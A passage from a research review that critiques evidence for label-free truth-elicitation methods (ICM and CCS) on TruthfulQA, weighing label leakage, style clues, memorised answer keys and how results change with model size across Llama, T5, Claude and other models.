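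One informal result suggests the opposite. In *Replication of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM)*, the programmer mychiffonn left out the consistency step and scored between 56% and 60% in four runs on 100 TruthfulQA examples. The base model scored about 65% zero-shot. These figures are weak evidence that ICM depends almost entirely on the consistency step, because the replication was an unreviewed coding exercise that used different models and used ICM's labels only as examples in a prompt. With 100 examples, each score also has a standard error of about five points. The scores are well below the 73% or so that Shrivastava and colleagues got from random labels, so something other than the missing step probably lowered them.

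Another leak, between the training and test sets, could affect the test score directly. Wen and colleagues divided 3,560 claims into 2,560 for training and 1,000 for testing, but they do not say whether they kept all the answers to a question in the same set. If they split the claims at random, a test claim from a question with four answers would have about a 98% chance of sharing that question with at least one training claim.

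This would matter because many of the reference answers are paraphrases of one another. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that this was deliberate, because it made it easier to grade answers that models wrote themselves. A model could therefore train on the claim that a song is about smoking weed and then be tested on the claim that it is about smoking marijuana. Such an overlap would raise the scores for both ICM and gold labels, so it could not explain why the two are so close. Removing the consistency rule would not remove the overlap, so Wen and colleagues' experiment cannot rule it out.

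### Answers that look true

TruthfulQA's true and false answers also differ in form. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the question. The method first rules out any answer that implies another, since only one option is correct. For example, if one option says a song is about smoking weed and another says it is about smoking marijuana, both must be wrong. It also looks for the odd one out, because the false answers often resemble one another. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was used to apply both tricks, the method reached 66.6%, compared with 22.4% for random guessing.

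Both tricks require several answers to the same question. The model cannot use them in Wen and colleagues' tests, where it is given one claim at a time. But while ICM is labelling the training data, its prompt contains rival answers, and the search is designed to label related claims soon after one another. The model could therefore use these tricks to produce better training labels, even with no gold labels in the consistency rule.

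In response to Turner's work, Evans and colleagues released a version of TruthfulQA with one correct and one incorrect option per question. Each incorrect option expresses the intended misconception and, where possible, is similar in format and length to the correct one. Models' scores on the old and new versions correlated closely, and nearly all models did better on the new one. Evans and colleagues argue that capable models would have done better on the original version if its extra options had given them useful clues, and conclude that past results are probably valid.

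That argument rules out heavy use of the tricks but not moderate use, since guesses are right more often with two options than with five. Suppose a model knows the answer to 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest. It would score 70% with two options and 52% with five. If it could also solve a third of the unknown questions by finding the odd one out, its five-option score would rise to 68%, still below its two-option score. The models in the comparison also had not been trained on TruthfulQA, whereas ICM's final model is trained on thousands of its claims.

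The new version also contains stylistic clues to the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on half of the items, showing it the two answers but not the question. It scored 83% on the other half. Some of that 83% reflects knowledge of the world rather than stylistic clues, because many TruthfulQA answers are full sentences that restate the question. For example, a model can judge whether San Francisco gets less rain than Boston without seeing the question.

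Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, separated the two by using a classifier that has no knowledge of the world. It uses only six features of an answer:

- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how much it hedges
- its length in words
- the average length of its words
- how varied its vocabulary is

Logistic regression on these features reached 68.9% accuracy on the 790 pairs in the new version, where chance is 50%. Namjoo and colleagues kept the two answers to each question together when they split the data, so the classifier could not learn from one answer how to label the other.

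Negation matters most, as accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negations. The project page for *Judging by the Cover* reports that 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Marking an answer True if it opens with a negation and False otherwise would therefore score (25% + 94%)/2 = 59.5%, about the same as the plain base model on the claims that Wen and colleagues used. But negation also reflects content here, because the questions invite people to repeat a myth and the correct answer is often "no".

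Labels based only on these six features would agree with the gold labels about 69% of the time, so the features could explain only part of a 90.9% score. Other clues might explain more of it. ICM would tend to use such clues because it rewards labels that are easy to predict from one another, and "answers that begin with No are True" is an easy pattern to learn from a prompt.

In one informal run of the method, the language model explained its labels partly by whether a claim was "nuanced" or "exaggerated". A comment on *How does an LLM explain it's unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?* describes this as a shortcut that does not fit the dataset's purpose. The audit suggests the shortcut would be fairly weak, at least for hedging words, because dropping the hedging feature lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.9 points.

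### What happens when the style is reversed

Namjoo and colleagues also built 131 new pairs of answers about the same kinds of misconception, but with the clues reversed, so that the false answers are longer and contain the negations and hedges, while the true answers are short positive statements. A language model wrote the pairs, a second one checked them, and people verified them against sources. The researchers trained probes on activations from nine small models, using TruthfulQA's gold labels, and tested the probes on these pairs and on 131 ordinary factual pairs.

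| Model | Reversed clues, trained on all of TruthfulQA | Reversed clues, trained on a cleaned subset | Ordinary facts, trained on all of TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

The Llama probe did much worse than chance when the clues pointed the wrong way, so it had learned to rely on them. Namjoo and colleagues selected the 476 pairs in the cleaned subset so that the six features could barely distinguish true from false. Training on this subset significantly improved accuracy for five of the nine models. Training the Llama probe on a random subset of the same size gave no such improvement, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the gain.

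These results mainly cast doubt on the supervised ceiling. A probe can score well on TruthfulQA partly by learning the style of its answers, which would help explain why Liu and colleagues' supervised probes did so poorly on other datasets. The results are less informative about ICM, because Namjoo and colleagues used small models without fine-tuning them, while Wen and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters. A larger model may have enough knowledge to judge the answers without relying on their style, but its score on the original benchmark can't show whether it does.

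Some evidence suggests that style matters less for models that have not trained on TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues ranked 14 open models by their accuracy on the full benchmark and on the cleaned subset, and the two rankings correlated at 0.915. Rankings on random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full-benchmark ranking, so removing the clues changed the ranking only slightly more than removing questions at random did.

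### A memorised answer key

Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA with its answers in 2021, and Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024. The model's training data may therefore include the questions alongside lists of correct and incorrect answers. Wen and colleagues give four reasons to think that this kind of contamination is not a serious problem.

Their first reason, that zero-shot accuracy was close to chance, is weak because a prompt that fails to elicit a model's knowledge of the world can also fail to elicit memorised answers. The original prompt did elicit less than the model could do, since Shrivastava and colleagues raised accuracy both by adding randomly labelled examples and by removing a stray space.

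The second reason is that Wen and colleagues turned the benchmark into True-or-False judgements. This makes it harder for a model to succeed by reciting a passage it has seen, because it must now answer "True" or "False" instead of continuing the text. But the questions and answers can keep their original wording, so a model that remembered which answers were listed as "correct" would only need to learn to label them "True", and ICM's examples could teach it to do so.

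Wen and colleagues also cite evidence that Qwen models improve on benchmarks even when trained with random rewards, apparently because of leaked data, whereas Llama models do not. This is useful but indirect evidence about Llama in general. Llama did improve on TruthfulQA when its prompt contained random labels. The more natural explanation is that it learned the format of the task, but the gain shows how hard it is to tell a memorised answer from ordinary knowledge that a poor prompt has hidden.

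Their last reason is that ICM also worked on private chatbot training data that was certainly not in Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining data. This shows that ICM doesn't need contamination to work. But that experiment used a different model, and its data concerned which response was more helpful, harmless and honest, so it cannot rule out that Llama had memorised TruthfulQA.

Contamination would probably help both ICM and gold-label training, so it could explain why both scored above 90%, but it doesn't explain well why ICM came so close to the gold-label score. The cleaned subset from Namjoo and colleagues does not solve the contamination problem, because it consists of original TruthfulQA pairs.

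Mistakes in TruthfulQA's answer key could be used to test for memorisation. In a discussion of *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a critic claimed that many items have bad labels. One of the benchmark's creators replied that the critic had given only one disputed example, but acknowledged that the benchmark contains mistakes. If a model has memorised the key, it should agree with the key even on these items, where a model that judges truth well should disagree. Researchers could have experts find such items and then check whether ICM's labels match the key. There may be too few items for a precise estimate, but frequent matches would be hard to explain without memorisation.

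### Myths that somebody has already corrected

Even without leakage, style clues or memorisation, a high score would mean something narrower than "the model knows what is true". To include a misconception in TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues had to know it was one, and they gave a source for the correct answer. A model may have been trained on that source or others like it. Its training text contains the claim that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but also articles explaining that it doesn't.

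A model that learned the right answer from published corrections still knows it. Most people who know that cracking your knuckles doesn't cause arthritis also read it somewhere. If ICM's result holds up, it shows that a model can choose labels that agree with the corrections even where the myth is popular. That would be useful wherever experts have published the right answer but the people available to label data are likely to get it wrong.

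The result is much weaker evidence about false beliefs that nobody has corrected. Until the 1980s, doctors generally blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then showed that a bacterium causes most of them. If a language model were trained only on text from before 1980, the medical textbooks, newspapers and popular advice in its training data would all support the stress theory, which would also fit well with many other claims about diet, rest and treatment. An algorithm that looks for labels that predict one another would probably mark the theory True.

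Even a score of 100% on TruthfulQA could not show whether a method labels claims by what is true or by what reliable sources accept. The two approaches would give almost exactly the same answers, because Lin and colleagues used reliable sources to decide the gold labels. The answers would differ only where those sources are wrong, and the benchmark includes such items only by accident.

Coherence could still help with some errors that nobody has corrected, because a false belief may conflict with measurements or other facts elsewhere in the training data. A model that learned all these facts might predict the false belief less easily than the people who hold it would expect. But TruthfulQA does not test this either, since the model can learn the correction directly from the text, without inferring it.

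In the discussion below Wen and colleagues' announcement, a researcher wrote that the important cases are those in which a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else. The people who wrote TruthfulQA's answer key want to hear the truth, so on this benchmark a model that gives the answer they want will agree with one that gives its own judgement.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

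ICM's score should fall under different conditions depending on which explanation is right. Researchers could change one condition at a time and compare ICM with gold labels, random labels and zero-shot prompting, using the same model and a prompt without the stray space.

| Explanation | Change to the experiment | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels in the consistency rule | Use a rule that depends only on the text of the answers | ICM falls, but gold-label training does not |
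| Shared questions in training and test data | Keep all answers to a question on the same side | ICM and gold-label training both fall |
| Style clues | Rewrite test claims so that the clues point the wrong way | Accuracy falls sharply, perhaps below 50% |
| Memorised answer key | Write new questions about well-known myths | Accuracy falls on the new questions |
| Corrections in the training data | Use beliefs that experts corrected only after the model's training data ends | ICM marks the old beliefs True |

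Someone who has not seen the gold labels could easily make a consistency rule by marking which pairs of answers contradict each other and which are paraphrases. On the question about cities, this rule would allow at most one of the four to be the biggest, but it would not show that all four are wrong.

Two independent samples of about 200 claims each would be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% roughly 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Each claim should come from a different question.

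The last row of the table is the hardest to test, because few widely held beliefs are overturned in any given year. Researchers could add artificial cases by training a model further on invented documents. Most would repeat a false claim, a few would report observations that conflict with it, and none would state that it is false. Researchers could then check whether ICM labels the popular claim or the conclusion supported by the observations as true.

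A failure on such cases could have two causes. The model might not have learned the truth, or it might have learned it but ICM settled on the popular belief anyway. Training the same model on gold labels for some of the cases and testing it on unrelated ones would help distinguish these causes. If that model labelled the false beliefs as false and the ICM-trained model did not, the knowledge was available and the search for coherent labels missed it. If neither did, the model may have had no such knowledge for a label-free method to elicit.

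## How results change with the model

A label-free method may score higher on a stronger model, but its gap to training on gold labels may not narrow, because a stronger model can also learn more from the labels. A method that trails gold-label training on one model might still match it on a stronger one.

### CCS on six models

Burns and colleagues report an average accuracy of 71.2% for CCS and 83.7% for supervised probes, but the shortfall varies widely between models. In the table, the shortfall is the supervised probe's accuracy minus that of CCS, and the last column measures recovery from calibrated zero-shot prompting.

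| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | PCA probe | CCS | Supervised probe | CCS shortfall | Gap recovered by CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 65.7% | 62.1% | 79.8% | 17.7 points | −14% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 77.0% | 78.5% | 86.1% | 7.6 points | 22% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 16.4 points | 26% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 68.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% | 13.1 points | 49% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 78.8% | 82.1% | 89.8% | 7.7 points | 18% |
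| T0 | 90.5% | 65.3% | 77.6% | 90.5% | 12.9 points | No gap |

CCS comes closest to the supervised probe on DeBERTa and UnifiedQA, but on T5 it recovers the largest share of the gap between zero-shot answers and the probe. T5's zero-shot answers were not much better than guessing.

Apart from T0, the models rank in the same order with CCS as with the supervised probe. From lowest score to highest, they are GPT-J, RoBERTa, T5, DeBERTa and UnifiedQA. UnifiedQA scores about 12 points higher than GPT-J with the supervised probe and about 20 points higher with CCS. Truth therefore seems easier to find without labels in models where it is also easier to find with them. Size does not explain the order, since GPT-J, with six billion parameters, is larger than both RoBERTa and DeBERTa but scores lowest.

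The models also differ in how much labelled training they had before the experiment. RoBERTa and DeBERTa learned to fill in masked words, so they cannot easily answer questions zero-shot. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned both on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it, before running CCS on them. CCS used no labels, but labelled training on a task close to judging truth had already shaped the activations it used.

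This fine-tuning cannot fully explain DeBERTa's good result, because RoBERTa had the same fine-tuning and the largest shortfall. On Amazon reviews, CCS also reached about 94% on DeBERTa both with and without the fine-tuning, though the two tests used different prompts.

UnifiedQA is T5 with further training on labelled questions and answers, so comparing the two gives some idea of what such training does. The extra training raised the supervised score by 5.2 points and the CCS score by 10.6, so CCS trailed the supervised score by 7.7 points instead of 13.1. Training a model to answer questions may therefore make the right answer more salient in its activations. If so, CCS's success on UnifiedQA depends partly on the labels used in that training.

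A more serious problem with T0 is that its developers trained it on nine of the ten datasets, including some of the test items, so its zero-shot answers were as accurate as the supervised probe. CCS still scored 12.9 points lower, and the PCA probe 25.2 points lower. A label-free probe can therefore find something other than the correct answers even when the model has learned them, gives them when asked, and represents them in a form that a supervised linear probe can read.

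When Burns and colleagues trained one CCS probe on all ten datasets together, its accuracy on T0 rose from 77.6% to 84.8%. The average for the other five models rose by only 0.3 points. One possible explanation is that T0 represents dataset-specific features very prominently, and that these features matter less when one probe has to fit all the datasets.

T0's result also comes from a different part of the network than T5's and UnifiedQA's. All three models have an encoder and a decoder, and Burns and colleagues used whichever generally gave CCS a lower loss, which can be measured without labels. They used the decoder for T0 and the encoder for the other two. For encoder activations, they gave the encoder both the question and the proposed answer. For decoder activations, they gave the question to the encoder and the answer to the decoder. The choice made little difference for UnifiedQA on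 ordinary prompts (82.1% with the encoder and 81.0% with the decoder), but it may have mattered more for T0.

### Accuracy by layer

Burns and colleagues took all these scores from the last layer. When they ran CCS on every second layer, the middle layers did better than the final ones for T5 and UnifiedQA. They saw this as evidence that CCS does not just recover the model's outputs, since the last layer is closest to the outputs and should otherwise have done best.

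Using only the last layer makes comparisons between models less reliable. If truth is easiest to find in the middle layers of one model and the late layers of another, last-layer scores will favour the second model even if CCS could do equally well on both. Using each model's best layer would be fairer, but finding that layer requires labels.

A researcher could instead choose the layer with the lowest CCS loss, as Burns and colleagues did when choosing between encoder and decoder. This risks selecting a less accurate probe, because the CCS loss rewards confidence. Of the two UnifiedQA probes that Fry and colleagues trained on BoolQ, the more confident one was far less accurate, and it could easily have had the lower loss.

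CCS accuracy also varied by layer in Wen and colleagues' experiments, and they reported the score from the best layer. Larger models have more layers to choose from. Llama 3.1 70B has 80, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32. If every layer gave independent random guesses on 1,000 items, the best of 80 would average about 54.2% and the best of 32 about 53.8%. The extra layers alone would therefore give the larger model an advantage of less than half a point.

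### ICM on two sizes of Llama

ICM's main TruthfulQA score comes from the 70B model and its main GSM8K score from the 8B model, so these scores cannot show how model size affects results. Shrivastava and colleagues matched the same models to the same benchmarks, so their results for simpler methods cannot show this either.

Wen and colleagues ran ICM on TruthfulQA with the 8B model to test how much ICM's starting labels matter. That experiment did not compare ICM with training on gold labels, so it does not show how ICM's shortfall changes with model size. A co-author reproduced the paper's findings on the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which makes it less likely that ICM works only on Llama. Anthropic has not published that model's size, so the replication does not show the effect of size either.

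Comparing ICM with gold labels on both Llama models would help, because the models come from the same developer and generation. But results at two sizes would be weak evidence about a larger model, because different trends could fit them equally well. For example, if ICM's shortfall were four points at 8B and one point at 70B, it might keep falling by three points for every ninefold increase in size, which would put ICM two points ahead of gold labels at about 600 billion parameters. It might instead level off, leaving ICM slightly behind.

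Even the narrowing in this example might be noise. On 1,000 independent claims, the difference between ICM and gold labels has a standard error of about 1.25 points at the 70B model's accuracy. The change in that difference between the two models would have a standard error of at least 1.8 points, so a three-point narrowing would not be statistically significant.

The consistency rule that relies on gold labels could also make ICM appear to improve with model size, because the rule helps more when most of the model's separate judgements are right. If it works like a majority vote among five answers with independent errors, it would add 14 points to a model with 73% accuracy but only eight to one with 60%. The larger model's shortfall could then shrink because it benefits more from the leaked labels, even if ICM were no better at finding truth. A larger model may also have memorised more of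 the published answer key, though that would help gold-label training too.

### Reward models on two versions of Claude

Wen and colleagues compare a weaker and a stronger model more directly in their experiments with reward models, though these experiments test preferences more than truth. They trained the reward models from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet, using either ICM's labels or human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products.

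| Average accuracy on RewardBench with ICM's labels | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| 512 examples | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 5,000 examples | 0.69 | 0.79 |

Using Sonnet instead of the weaker Haiku raised ICM's score by 10 or 11 points, compared with 5 or 6 points from about ten times as much data. But with 5,000 examples, ICM slightly beat human labels on Haiku and trailed them on Sonnet.

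The published figures suggest the same pattern with 512 examples. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled examples beat 512 human labels by 15.2% on Haiku and 6% on Sonnet. The accuracy with 512 human labels was therefore about 0.60 on Haiku and 0.75 on Sonnet if these are relative gains, or 0.54 and 0.73 if they are percentage points. In either case, ICM with 512 examples beat 512 human labels by at least three points on Haiku and by at most about one point on Sonnet.

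Much of Sonnet's advantage with human labels came from two difficult parts of the test, one on chat and one on maths. Most of the reward models were close to chance on these, but Sonnet reached 0.66 with 5,000 human labels. Wen and colleagues explain that a label-free method can only draw on abilities the model already has, whereas good labels can add to them. They still expect label-free methods to do better once models broadly surpass people at the tasks, because human labels would then limit performance, but the Haiku and Sonnet results do not test this prediction.

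The same pattern might not appear on TruthfulQA, because the larger Llama already scores 92% there when trained on gold labels. A stronger model trained the same way could score at most eight points higher.

The paper's main claim about chatbots also changed between versions. The original version reported that a chat assistant trained from the Haiku base model without human labels outperformed a similar one trained with human labels, and Wen and colleagues repeated this in their announcement. In that experiment, ICM labelled 6,000 examples from a set of nearly 400,000, and a first reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels.

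Wen and colleagues then used each reward model to train an assistant over 20,000 rounds of reinforcement learning. The label-free assistant won 60% of the comparisons between the two, which were scored by a third reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both assistants fell well short of the publicly released Haiku, which had much longer training on far more data and won 92% of its comparisons against the assistant trained with human labels.

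In the revised version, the assistant is based on Claude 4 Sonnet and only matches its human-supervised counterpart on average. It scores higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding. The change from beating human labels to matching them fits the reward-model results, but the original used a much larger dataset as well as a different model. The comparison at 5,000 examples is better evidence of the model's effect because it holds the amount of data fixed.

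### Values and malicious commands

Studies of moral and value judgements have tested ICM on a wider range of models. The labels record what people think, so these studies cannot show whether ICM finds truth, but they do show how much its results vary between models.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested four base models. On ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral scenarios, ICM scored about 12 points higher with Llama 3.1 70B than with the 8B version. But it did about as well with OLMo2, which has 13 billion parameters, as with the 70B model. Results with Mistral, which has only 7 billion, were less consistent across tasks. ICM reached 96% on commonsense moral judgements, but only 60% on judging which of two outcomes was more pleasant, compared with 82% for the 70B Llama. Training data and methods can therefore matter as much as a tenfold difference in size.

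*Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* tested a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen-3 and OLMo-3 families. It compared ICM's labels with gold labels as prompt examples on four datasets. ICM's labels did better in eight of the 24 comparisons.

The effect of size depended on the dataset. On survey questions from 13 countries, only Llama 70B fully matched gold labels, and most of the other models recovered between half and two thirds of the gain from gold labels. On a dataset of users' preferred response styles, the smaller model in each family gained more from ICM, possibly because the larger models had less room to improve. With OLMo-3 7B, ICM's examples performed worse than zero-shot prompting on three of the four datasets, which the researchers attribute to the model having learned too little about the groups' values. They used the same search settings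 for every model, so settings poorly suited to this one could also have contributed.

Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B in their test with malicious computer commands. When nearly all the training sequences were safe, the label-free methods did poorly with both models, but the probe trained on easier labelled data improved from an AUROC of 0.67 with the 8B model to 0.87 with the 70B model. The label-free methods did not find the difference between safe and malicious commands in the larger model, even though that model evidently represented it well enough for a simple probe to use.

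### Stronger models and popular misconceptions

In theory, label-free methods should improve as pretrained models do. According to Qiu and colleagues, self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the distribution that generated the data. A model that has learned more should usually approximate that distribution better, so labels that are coherent under the model should more often be correct.

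Misconceptions are a difficult case for this argument because a model that predicts human text better also predicts popular errors better. Lin and colleagues, who introduced TruthfulQA in 2021, found that the largest models were generally the least truthful when writing their own answers. Judging answers is a different task, and ICM's result on Llama 70B shows that a larger model need not be worse at it. But the TruthfulQA finding is a reason not to assume that larger models are more likely to choose the truth over a popular belief.

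Stronger models may also represent distracting features more clearly. Laurito and colleagues gave this explanation for why Alice's dislike of companies misled CCS probes on Chinchilla but not on the much smaller Mistral-7B. If they are right, some failures of label-free probes could become more common as models improve.

The evidence on truthfulness comes from fairly old models. Apart from informal replications, none of these studies reports a label-free TruthfulQA score for a model released after 2024. Even Canavan and colleagues' tests from February 2026 use only Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. The value-judgement studies include newer models, such as Qwen-3 and OLMo-3, but they use survey questions, so their results can't be used to judge how well the methods handle misconceptions.

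Outside researchers generally cannot run ICM or CCS on the strongest commercial models, because ICM needs a base model's probabilities for "True" and "False", CCS needs activations, and developers tend not to release either. Researchers could run both methods on TruthfulQA with the base versions of Qwen-3 and OLMo-3. However, newer models have had more opportunity to learn TruthfulQA's published answers, so higher scores on the original questions could come from memorization.
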